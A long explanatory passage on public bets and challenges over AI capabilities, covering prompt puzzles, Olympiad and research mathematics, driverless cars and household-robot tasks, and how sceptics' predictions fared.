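Some of the trouble may have come from how models split up text. A model may not treat a pair of characters such as `#A` as a single chunk, and can split it differently depending on the characters around it. One Manifold user replaced the four symbols with plain letters and added a few instructions, and GPT-4 then made only one mistake on the original problem. The entrant mgraczyk (2024) also changed the symbols to single letters. He divided the row into the part already checked, the pair being checked and the part still to come, and had the model apply one written rule at a time.

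A commenter on Manifold called the winning solution "comically long and verbose". The user choltha, who won a smaller prize, took a similar approach. In his prompt, based on one by another entrant, aniemerg, the model numbered the symbols and each symbol kept its number from one step to the next. The model then went through the row pair by pair, writing down what happened to each pair, even if nothing changed, and what to carry over into the next row. With a plain prompt, the model had to keep track of the row while working out what to do with it.

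The strongest argument on Taelin's side comes from these prompts, because the entrants had worked out a reliable method and the model only had to follow it. His first post had been about learning a new rule from a short description, as a child might. The win shows that a transformer can carry out a long procedure on problems it has never seen, but not that the models of April 2024 could have devised the procedure. The win does contradict his statement that they had no ability to reason outside their training data, because there are about 17 million possible 12-symbol rows and the test drew them at random.

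### Seven symbols, twelve and twenty

The example in Taelin's first post had only seven symbols, `A# B# B# #A B# #A #B`, which reduce to `#A B# B#` in seven steps. Readers took this as the challenge and got models to solve it. When he set the length at twelve, they accused him of moving the goalposts. Taelin answered that the seven-symbol row had been only an example. He apologised, called his original statement "absolutely wrong" and agreed that GPTs could obviously solve problems of that length. He pointed out that there are only 16,384 seven-symbol problems, so somebody could list all the answers.

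The readers' interpretation was fair, since Taelin had told people to "just show them this prompt" and the prompt contained that row. But the new terms also made the task easier in one respect, because the challenge allowed thousands of words of help, while the first post was about a plain description of the rules. Taelin wrote that he had chosen twelve symbols in good faith, so that a solution would be possible, and that he was not confident of keeping his money. So the $10,000 was staked on a weaker claim than the one that had attracted attention.

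He still held the stronger claim, with no money on it, that no GPT of any size would ever handle 20-symbol problems without running code. Such a problem takes at most 10 × 10 = 100 steps. He thought a dedicated person could solve these problems almost perfectly, and cited the human calculators of the Mathematical Tables Project, who multiplied 20-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy.

Going from 36 steps to 100 doesn't look like a barrier in principle. A model that gets each step right 99.7% of the time will finish a 36-step problem about 90% of the time and a 100-step problem about 74% of the time. A longer row also makes each step harder to copy, but a lower error rate would make up for that. Users found that the same kind of prompt worked on Claude 3 Opus and failed on Sonnet, a cheaper and weaker model from the same family, which counts against the view that improving a transformer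 cannot help.

No published test appears to settle the 20-symbol claim for the models of 2025 and 2026. The Manifold market asked whether GPT-5 would consistently solve rows of at least 20 symbols from Taelin's plain prompt without running code, which is a harder test than his challenge. At one point traders put the chance at 79%. Better evidence comes from mathematics. Taelin had reasoned that GPTs would never manage long symbolic manipulations and so would never prove hard theorems, but OpenAI's solutions to ten open questions in August 2026 included computer-checked proofs, which consist of such manipulations. Companies rarely publish details of their models, but if OpenAI's are still transformers, as most people assume, his broader claim proved wrong within two and a half years.

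### The cheapest prompt

After Bob's win, Taelin offered $2,500 to whoever had submitted the cheapest working prompt, which now had to solve at least 10 of 12 problems of varying difficulty. Choltha won with Claude 3 Opus at a cost of $2.76 for all twelve. Another entrant, ismellpillows, had solved 11 of the 12 with an old version of GPT-4 for $1.85.

The two men disagreed about whether the deadline covered test results as well as prompts. Ismellpillows had posted the hash of his prompt in time but published his test results afterwards, and choltha argued that the results were late. Ismellpillows replied that the rules mentioned only when people had to submit prompts, but he congratulated choltha and said he was not arguing over the money. Ismellpillows's prompt therefore did not win the prize, although it was the cheapest.

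Other entries failed for reasons mostly unrelated to the model's reasoning. One solved 8 of the 12 problems, and three of its four failures happened because the model reached its output limit of 4,096 tokens. Someone else reported that ChatGPT had succeeded on a row that was already fully reduced, so the answer was the same as the question. He then got ChatGPT to solve a harder one, but choltha noticed that it had run a program to do it.

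### A dare about Ancient Greek

More recently, Filan (2026), in *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, dared people who knew no Ancient Greek to get a correct answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from chapter 3 of a beginners' Greek textbook. The model had got it wrong, and Filan, who had been studying the language for a week, could see the mistakes. He would tell participants only whether an answer was right, and passing on the solution counted as cheating. He wanted to imitate a situation in which an AI can do a job but its user cannot check the work.

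A::B entrants could check any answer with a short program and use the results to improve their prompts. Filan's challengers had no such check, and the model often confirmed wrong answers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent about $100 running a team of AI agents on the exercise, and both of his attempts failed. On 18 April 2026 Filan added a prize of $100 and a Greek textbook, open until 1 June, and he reported a success the next day.

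Filan had also relaxed his terms, which originally required pure Attic, the dialect of classical Athens. He changed the requirement to standard Ancient Greek after someone pointed out that at least one word in the exercise itself was not Attic.

### Lists of failures without a prize

Many critics have published examples of AI failures without offering money. In January 2020 Gary Marcus wrote about simple prompts that GPT-2 got wrong. One described two trophies on a table and another being added, and GPT-2 gave the total as five. That August he and Ernest Davis published a similar list for GPT-3 in *MIT Technology Review*. In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

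In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* about nonsense questions that he and David Bender had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been carried across Egypt for the second time, and it answered October 2016. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it did not know that it did not know what it was saying.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a different kind of example on the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, one that included a reason why models would fail. If someone pushes a table, an object lying on it moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this because everyone finds it obvious, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it.

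| Published examples | Date | Later result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus on GPT-2 | January 2020 | A newer GPT-3 got five to seven of nine right, June 2022 | About 2 years 5 months |
| Marcus and Davis on GPT-3 | August 2020 | A newer GPT-3 got four and a half of six right, June 2022 | About 1 year 10 months |
| LeCun's moved table | January 2022 | GPT-4 answered correctly, March 2023 | About 14 months |
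| Hofstadter and Bender's nonsense questions | June 2022 | GPT-3 rejected such questions when told that it could | About a week |

Alexander scored the model answers to the two Marcus lists himself in *My Bet*, and he had an interest in the outcome. Even by his count, the newer model still failed several prompts that most adults would find easy.

Hofstadter's examples lasted the shortest time. Within about a week, a LessWrong user showed that GPT-3 would turn down nonsense questions after a short instruction that some questions might be nonsense. Hofstadter was right that the model made up answers without such an instruction, but he was wrong about its ability, since it could often tell nonsense from sense. In an interview the following year, he said that the progress of AI had shaken some of his core beliefs.

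LeCun was wrong about what text contains. Perhaps no book explains that things on a table move with it, but many describe people carrying trays and spilling drinks. A model can apparently work out the rule from enough such descriptions.

### Old examples and new ones

Critics reply that a company can fix the published examples without fixing the weakness behind them. This can happen through contamination, when the examples end up in a model's training data, as LeCun's could have as soon as the podcast came out. Marcus also says that his main claim in 2022 was broader than any list of examples, and was that more training data alone would not stop models from making things up or reasoning badly.

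The obvious test is a new set of questions of the same kind, and A::B allowed this because a program could produce a fresh row for every attempt. *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) applied the idea to more than a hundred kinds of task, including algebra, logic and games. Its programs generate new problems at whatever difficulty the user chooses and check the answers automatically. On the hard settings, o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length, solved 63.5% of the problems, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose model, solved 40.3%.

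Scores fell steeply between the easy settings and the hard ones. o3-mini's scores fell by 72 percentage points on coding tasks and 34 on graph problems, which concern networks of linked points. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that models may be recognising familiar templates more than reasoning. The experiment cannot establish that, because people also do worse on harder problems. To show that a model relies on old examples, a researcher has to test it on old and new problems of equal difficulty.

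In another experiment, however, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, only on algorithmic tasks. Its score on algebra, which it had not practised, rose from 24% to 53%, and its geometry score rose from 1% to 23%. Memorised answers could not have produced those gains. But training on algebra or games slightly lowered the model's score on ARC puzzles.

Counting letters is a smaller example that has had new variants for years. Users had long mocked models for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, people noticed that its chat version miscounted the b's in "blueberry", which suggests that success on "strawberry" had not carried over to the new word. But when somebody asked twelve models the "blueberry" question, more than half were always right, and only GPT-5's chat version was wrong every time. OpenAI's other versions of GPT-5 answered correctly.

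## Bets and challenges over mathematics

Victor Taelin argued that language models would never prove hard theorems because they could not carry out long manipulations of symbols. Others made predictions about mathematics directly. Two of the best known came from a former International Mathematical Olympiad contestant and a working number theorist, and both men underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics.

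### An Olympiad gold medal by 2025

Each country sends six school students to the Olympiad. They get three problems on each of two days, with four and a half hours a day to solve them. A full solution earns seven points, so the maximum is 42, and about 8% of contestants win a gold medal.

In November 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky were looking for a prediction on which they disagreed. Most of their disagreements concerned events too far off to be useful, such as whether the world economy would double within four years, but they also disagreed about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an AI built before the contest less than an 8% chance of winning gold under human time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%. Christiano also gave an AI less than a 4% chance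 of solving the hardest problem, which he defined in advance as problem 6 in most cases.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation rather than money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, because he had given that outcome 16% and Christiano had given it 8%. One bit is a doubling, so somebody who had trusted the two men equally should then give Yudkowsky twice the weight. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%, a ratio of about 1.1. Christiano later said readers could reasonably change their minds by less, since neither man had thought hard about the question.

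Christiano at first thought 2025 was out of reach, but he raised his estimate to 8% the same week after looking up old problems and the scores needed for a medal. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he called his first reaction a classic case of overestimating how hard the tasks in one's own field are. A contestant can sometimes win gold with four solutions out of six, and some types of problem, including most geometry, suit a mechanical method. He thought a specialised theorem-proving program might get a lucky year, but considered it very unlikely that a language model would solve hard problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

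Before the 2025 contest he explained how he would judge the result. The AI had to solve enough problems, with no partial credit, and finish within four and a half hours a day. A company could not make a hundred attempts and report only the one that won. He would accept a company's own marking if it looked defensible.

Google DeepMind had come close in 2024 with 28 points, a silver-medal score, but experts had translated the problems into formal language and the computation had taken two to three days. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that in July 2025 a version of Google's Gemini read the problems in ordinary English and solved five of the six within the time limit. The contest's coordinators marked its proofs and gave it 35 points, exactly the gold threshold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental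 model, whose proofs three former medallists had marked for the company. Christiano confirmed that an AI had won gold, so Yudkowsky received his bit.

Neither model solved problem 6, a combinatorics problem, so Christiano's other forecast held. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal depended a good deal on which problems were set. Evan Chen, the US team's coach, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems. He rated the five that the models solved between 5 and 25, and the sixth 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. Existing models could already solve most problems at that level some of the time. The new models' achievement was reliability, since each had one chance to submit and made no logical errors in five proofs.

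Christiano had allowed for a lucky year, though he had expected a different kind of program to benefit from it. He had also written in 2022 that a gold medal would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, or somewhat less if the machine could not solve the hardest problems.

After Google and OpenAI won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, doubters turned to whether AI could do mathematical research. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces comments by Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, and Daniel Litt. Buzzard said that he had arrived at Cambridge as a student with an Olympiad gold medal and had been in no position to help any of the research mathematicians there. Litt called the result immensely impressive, but he answered "Obviously not" to the question of whether an AI proof of the Riemann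 hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was now clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. One of his own recent papers had solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017. He also said that the remaining obstacles might fall soon, and he thought it pretty likely that many would fall during his career.

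### What Litt and Besiroglu agreed

By then Litt had already bet money against Tamay Besiroglu over AI in research mathematics. The bet grew out of a March 2025 thread in which Litt mocked predictions that AI would soon do everybody's job. He also said that models would probably do high-quality mathematical research within a couple of decades, and Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner.

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) gives the terms. The best models of March 2030 had to be able to write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics* published in 2025. They had to do new research without detailed guidance on the mathematics, using at most $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt meant that sum as a rough estimate of the cost of having a top mathematician produce such a paper. He would judge the papers himself, so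 the *Annals* did not have to accept them.

Besiroglu opened a prediction market on the bet, and its users soon found gaps in the terms. One asked whether a single paper would be enough. Litt answered that he understood the bet to be about a repeatable ability, but that people should expect Besiroglu to win if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis on its own before 2030. Another user suggested that AI might learn to write some kinds of *Annals* paper and not others. Litt acknowledged that he didn't know how to settle the bet if models wrote great papers only in some parts of number theory. He hoped the situation would be clearer than that, and intended to give Besiroglu the win if it wasn't.

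A third user argued that Besiroglu could win only if AI was about to transform the world. The *Annals* publishes around 40 papers a year. At $100,000 each, a company could match that for $4 million, and for $400 million it could produce a hundred times as much, which the user thought would be worth more than everything human mathematicians do in a year. The arithmetic is right, but the user assumed that a machine able to write one *Annals* paper could write as many as anybody would pay for, on any subject. Litt made much the same assumption.

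### First Proof

In January 2026 Litt was still telling the hosts of Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* that Olympiad gold was a pretty good baseline for what the leading models could do. Better evidence about research came the next month. In *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research. Each was a lemma, a smaller result that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger one. The mathematicians knew the answers but had never posted them anywhere, so no model could have trained on them. They released the answers in encrypted form, gave everyone a week to try the questions and offered no money.

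Publicly available models solved two of the ten problems. Groups of amateurs and professionals solved one more by linking several models together so that they could check one another's work. Google and OpenAI, using their own systems, solved eight between them, at least partly, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. OpenAI had at first said that six of its ten answers had a high chance of being correct, but mathematicians quickly found possible holes in at least one. Most of the other submissions looked convincing but were nonsense.

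The companies may have had stronger unreleased models, better software around them, or undisclosed human help. Google said that nobody had intervened in its system's work. But according to the introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, several other submissions seemed to come from week-long dialogues that mathematicians had checked, although the rules forbade mathematical help from people.

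The results prompted Litt to write the essay in which he said he expected to lose his bet. In the part that Marginal Revolution quotes, he said he had misjudged existing models, let alone the next ones, although he thought this showed more in the mood of his comments than in their content. He doubted that any part of mathematical research was in principle beyond machines. But he listed things he had not yet seen them do well, such as inventing a new technique, making an interesting definition, asking the right question, or carrying out an argument that the right expert would not find routine.

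The organisers invited companies and universities to enter a stricter second round, and tested four systems on ten new problems, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (2026). The systems were OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three programs that academic teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus, UCLA, and Princeton had built around public models. The results came out on 10 June 2026. Scientific American called the models useful but "deeply flawed" assistants for research, and Moskowitz's article for Harvard, *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, has the subheading "Humans still doing the heavy lifting".

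Those claims were about four systems, and the first round had already given a reason not to extend them to others, since the companies' private systems had beaten the public ones by eight problems to three. Google did not take part in the second round, and OpenAI entered a model that anyone could buy. The verdict was incomplete even as a description of AI in June, because three weeks earlier OpenAI had announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made about 80 years ago.

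### Open problems, May to November 2026

Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows only barely faster than *n*. The model showed that it can grow faster than he conjectured, and the mathematician Will Sawin then proved that, for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangements have more than *n* to the power 1.014 such pairs. Nobody yet knows the exact maximum. Timothy Gowers, a winner of the Fields Medal, said that if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals* he would have recommended it without hesitation. The result was close to what Besiroglu needed, but it was one paper, and the bet was about a repeatable ability in number theory.

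| Date in 2026 | Problem | AI system | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 May | Erdős's conjecture on unit distances | An OpenAI model | Mathematicians checked the proof, explained it and sharpened the result |
| 19 July | The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, put the problem to the model; others verified the answer by the next morning |
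| 1 August | Ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade | An internal version of OpenAI's Astra | OpenAI chose the problems |
| September | The Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow | An unreleased OpenAI model | Two mathematicians who had been working on related problems disputed the credit |
| 20 November | The Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859 | Anthropic's Claude | Alpöge guided the search |

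In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) noted that no single AI result had yet been "a world-beating breakthrough". That was accurate at the time but was out of date within about three months.

The ten results of 1 August persuaded Litt to concede. OpenAI said that it had spent less than $2,000 on each, while the bet allowed $100,000 per paper. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve. That number matters if the limit covers failed attempts, as at least one user of Besiroglu's market thought it should. OpenAI could then have failed on 49 problems for every one it solved and stayed within the limit.

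Litt told Be Giant that the condition had still not been met when he conceded, and gave two reasons why he had been wrong. First, he had expected models to do mathematics in a more human way, and had imagined that a model that could produce one *Annals* paper could produce any of them. That was "definitely not true", he said, though it might be in a year. The high-quality work that models were doing in August covered a fairly small part of what mathematicians do.

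His second reason was how quickly the models had acquired, or turned out not to need, the abilities whose absence had made him doubtful in 2025. He thought they still lacked many of the skills a human uses, but were so far ahead in other respects that they could make up for it.

Litt was right in 2025 that the models lacked certain human abilities, and by his own account he was still largely right in 2026. But he wrongly thought that a good paper required all of them. This kind of mistake is common among doubters who argue from a missing skill. Freeling had made a similar one about Havannah, and so had the people who expected Arimaa to need a new kind of program.

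### Would the Riemann proof have won the bet?

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, amounts to a tight limit on the error in a good formula for estimating how many primes lie below a given number. It is one of seven problems, including Navier–Stokes, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. These standing prizes were not designed to test machines.

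Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November 2026, sixteen months after Litt's "Obviously not". He released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that this is probably more Lean code than humans have ever written. The next day a group of independent mathematicians reported that several separate checking programs had accepted every step.

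Litt had said that an AI which proved the hypothesis on its own would win the bet for Besiroglu. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he began in an easier mathematical setting and guided Claude towards another where combining two ideas seemed possible. Late in the argument, Claude made a suggestion that he considers crucial. The proof was therefore a collaboration between Claude and a very capable mathematician who works for the company that makes it. Read strictly, the terms of the bet ruled out that much guidance. They also asked for papers, and there was no paper. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to turn the code into a readable proof passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable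 travesty of slop".

If Litt had not conceded in August, he and Besiroglu would have had a real argument in November. Litt had promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases, so he would probably have paid then.

The dispute over Navier–Stokes shows how hard it can be to tell what a machine did alone. Willison writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year, using Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex heavily. They had a breakthrough on 15 August, and rumours of it spread among mathematicians before OpenAI announced its own solution. Buckmaster complained publicly, and he and Alpöge rushed out their results. On the day of the Riemann announcement, they released a stronger solution than OpenAI's.

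It is hard to tell from announcements how often the models fail, because companies choose which problems to attempt and which successes to publish. The First Proof organisers, by contrast, set ten problems and marked every answer. A model can solve a small share of famous problems and still get ordinary lemmas wrong. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tries to measure the failure rate by testing models on a random sample of conjectures by human mathematicians. None of this weakens the evidence that the published problems are solved, and one success is enough to refute a claim that AI *cannot* solve such a problem.

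### Is solving problems only part of mathematics?

Many mathematicians have responded to these results by saying that there is more to their subject than solving problems. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) offers a way to sort such replies by rewriting the claim that AI can do research as a template: some AI tools will, at some expense and with some human supervision, accomplish some research tasks in some fields, with some rate of success and at some level of quality. People who disagree about whether AI can do mathematics often fill in each "some" differently.

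In his reply, Litt no longer doubts that AI can write a paper worthy of the *Annals*, only that it can write every such paper. People can still bet on this narrower claim. He had written terms for such a bet a year earlier, in Manifold's *AI outperforms humans in all mathematical research areas by 2028?* (2025). On 17 July 2028 he will decide whether publicly available AI tools outperform most professional mathematicians in every area of research, with very little human input. At one point traders gave this a 30% chance. His February essay instead narrows the claim to a list of particular skills, some of which would be hard to judge. For example, mathematicians may need decades to agree that a definition was interesting.

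Another reply is that a proof nobody can read does not tell anyone why a theorem is true. For now, nobody can read the Riemann proof. As a claim about machines, this reply is new and covers one system and one proof: Claude could not explain its proof to people in November 2026. It does not revive the earlier doubts about whether a machine could find such a proof. Two people could bet on the new claim by agreeing on a length, a date and a panel of experts who would have to follow the argument. The ten proofs of August and the Erdős result don't support a broader claim. Mathematicians read the Erdős proof, explained it and improved on it within weeks.

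The mathematician Collas (2026) was finishing a long essay on the subject when OpenAI announced its ten results, and reports being surprised that they "fitted the argument without altering it". Collas argues that the process of reaching a proof has a value of its own, which universities have never known how to pay for. That may well be true, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to keep employing mathematicians. But it is a claim about what research is for, not about whether machines can do it. It gives no reason to expect a machine to fail at any particular problem, so a doubter could not use it to write the terms of a bet.

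## Driving, robots and other physical work

Sceptics have done better on physical work than on mathematics. AI had clearly missed only two of Barnett and Besiroglu's seven milestones by their deadline, and these were the physical ones, washing dishes and driving. Marcus and Brundage excluded physical tasks from their bet. Some sceptics think this fits a pattern in which AI wins at games and exams, where the conditions are fixed and the result is easy to score, but disappoints at useful work in the world.

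In 2026, *Los Angeles Times* columnist Michael Hiltzik argued that engineers almost always solve a technology's hardest problems last, while the public expects progress to continue at its early speed. His main example was driverless cars, and he thinks one that can drive itself in all conditions may be decades away.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) makes the best case that robots are behind because they have had too few examples to learn from, and that they will improve as companies record more. The company, which trains AI models to control robots, starts from Moravec's paradox, the old observation that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, and the reverse. Evolution made people so good at handling objects that they cannot explain how they do it, so the text that language models learn from contains little of this skill.

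### Carmack against Atwood

In 2022, John Carmack, the programmer best known for the game *Doom*, made a $10,000 bet with Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programmers' question site Stack Overflow. Carmack bet that fully self-driving cars would be commercially available to passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. The bet is still open. The money will go to a charity the winner picks, and the two may adjust the sum for inflation. Atwood wrote in *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet* that he thought everyone was underestimating the difficulty, and he promised to celebrate if he lost.

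The cars must meet level 5 of a standard published by SAE, the American society of automotive engineers. A level 4 car drives itself without anyone ready to take over, but only in places and weather its maker has approved. A level 5 car has no such limits and can go anywhere a person could drive. Atwood's post makes exceptions only for natural disasters and emergencies. Once a passenger gets in and chooses a destination, the journey must require "zero human attention or interaction". A major city is any of the ten most populous in the United States.

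Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, runs the largest American driverless taxi service. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to hail a ride since 14 October. Waymo also carries passengers in Los Angeles, Phoenix and Dallas, so people can already buy a driverless ride in at least five of the ten largest American cities. If the terms had required level 4, Carmack would have a strong claim to the money.

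Waymo's service is still far from level 5. It operates within a boundary in each city, which Waymo expands in stages. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such expansion in October. Freeways are a bigger problem. Waymo had allowed its cars on them in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway driving in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction, and started again in late July, according to *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026).

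On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into another construction zone. The next day a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic on a San Francisco highway. California then banned the cars from its freeways until Waymo shows it has fixed the fault, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere, but said the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries (Kelety 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

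Atwood is therefore well ahead with three years left. The same kind of mistake happened again a few months after Waymo resumed service, which suggests that the cars had not learned to handle construction zones reliably. A ban alone would be weak evidence about what the cars can do, since regulators can be overcautious.

The terms could still lead to a dispute if the cars improve. Nobody can test a car in "all conditions", and Atwood's post names no judge to decide how many would be enough. It is also unclear whose attention has to be zero. A Waymo passenger needs to do nothing, but the company's staff sometimes help the car remotely.

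On the last day of 2020, comma.ai, which sells a driver-assistance system, made a similar offer to Elon Musk, betting $10,000 that Tesla would not reach level 5 in the coming year. Musk did not accept. Tesla North's *Tesla Autopilot vs Openpilot* (2021) reproduces his reply that he was confident Tesla's software would be much safer than the average driver that year, but could not speak for regulators. Being safer than the average driver is different from reaching level 5, because a car can be safer than people on the roads it handles and still need a person for the rest.

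### Brooks's scorecard

The roboticist Rodney Brooks co-founded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and once directed MIT's AI laboratory. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, robots and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and that others would happen "by" a given year or "not in my lifetime".

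In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from mid-2026, Brooks ruled on seven more of his predictions, some before their dates had arrived, which left 19 open. The table lists the predictions about driverless cars and robots whose outcomes he explains in his two 2026 updates.

| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | No earlier than | What has happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis with fixed stops in one major US city | 2021 | Brooks says early services were not driverless, because people helped remotely | Held, by his definition |
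| A fast lane where driverless cars communicate and drive close together | 2024 | None exists | Held |
| Taxis in ten major cities, using cars that people drive at other times | 2025 | Nobody runs such a service | Held |
| Driverless taxis in one major city with pick-up and drop-off anywhere | 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looked like this by the end of 2024 | Fell, though Brooks disputes it |
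| A city clears a sizeable area of human drivers for driverless cars | 2027 | No city has done so | Held |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | Waymo had 13 operating areas in November 2026 | Almost certain to hold |
| Laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Brooks knows of none | Held |
| Laboratory robot that carries a parcel from van to hallway | 2025 | Brooks knows of no plausible demonstration | Held |
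| The same parcel robot in service | 2028 | None | Almost certain to hold |
| Robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks | 2028 | None | Almost certain to hold |

Nine of the ten have held or almost certainly will. Waymo would have to grow nearly fourfold in 2027 for the one about fifty cities to fail.

That is a good record, but "no earlier than" predictions are easy to get right. In an online discussion of an earlier scorecard, *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), one reader pointed out that "flying cars no earlier than 2025" would still count as correct if flying cars arrived in 2060. Another answered that car executives were promising driverless cars within a few years in 2017, so Brooks was contradicting confident people. Both are right, because his dates were bold at the time but give little information about when anything will happen. He did worse when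 he predicted a latest date. He had expected some city to clear an area for driverless cars by 2031, and now says that this prediction is "in grave danger".

Brooks created a category called "hemming and hawing" for cases like Waymo, where the thing seems to have happened but differs from what its promoters promised. He objects that people still help the cars. Some staff answer passengers' calls, and others tell a car what to do when it can't handle a situation, for instance to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers earn around $20 for jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open.

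Waymo told Hiltzik that its software always controls the car, that a person chooses among several possible paths when the software is uncertain, and that nobody can drive the car remotely. Gwern, who judged Scott Alexander's picture bet, called Brooks's criticisms of Waymo "absurd to the point of dishonesty" in the 2025 discussion. He suggested replacing the yearly updates with a rock that says nothing in AI ever works. Other readers said that Brooks could never lose because he could always find some human involvement. They also objected to his claim to have foreseen a successor to deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, because the language models he credits are themselves deep learning. Hiltzik thanked Brooks for deflating hype.

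The critics have the better case on the taxis. Brooks's 2018 prediction did not mention remote staff, and he described the service he had in mind as what Uber and ordinary taxis already offered. By the end of 2024, eight years before the date he gave, a San Francisco passenger could get roughly that service with nobody in the driver's seat. In 2026 he also agreed to count services with remote help towards the fifty cities, where the looser definition could not make his prediction wrong.

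His underlying complaint is stronger as a point about cost. Remote staff reduce the savings from removing the driver, though a reader noted that factories gained a lot when one operator could run eight machines instead of one.

One of the new ten-year predictions in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) is that robots' dexterity in actual use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. Few roboticists would agree on how to measure "pathetic", so Brooks may face another dispute over definitions.

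### Fifteen chores

Benjie Holson, another roboticist, chose tasks that are easier to judge. In September 2025, disappointed by a robot boxing competition, he filmed himself doing household chores and offered a medal for a robot that could do the same. *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* required an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working on its own, and allowed it ten times as long as he had taken. Holson also reserved the right to be arbitrary about entries that broke the spirit of the challenge.

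| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up and button a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Find the right key on a ring and use it: Physical Intelligence, from an easier start |
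| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: unclaimed |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a sponge: Physical Intelligence | Wash peanut butter off its own gripper: Physical Intelligence | Scrub a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Holson had expected robots to do the easiest tasks within a month or two and the hardest within a year and a half. By mid-October, IHMC's robot had got through a door in 18 seconds, and Physical Intelligence published its results on 22 December. Robots had completed twelve of the fifteen tasks in little more than three months. Physical Intelligence's robot also peeled an orange, but broke the rules by using a tool. It could not attempt the dress shirt because its gripper was too wide for the sleeve.

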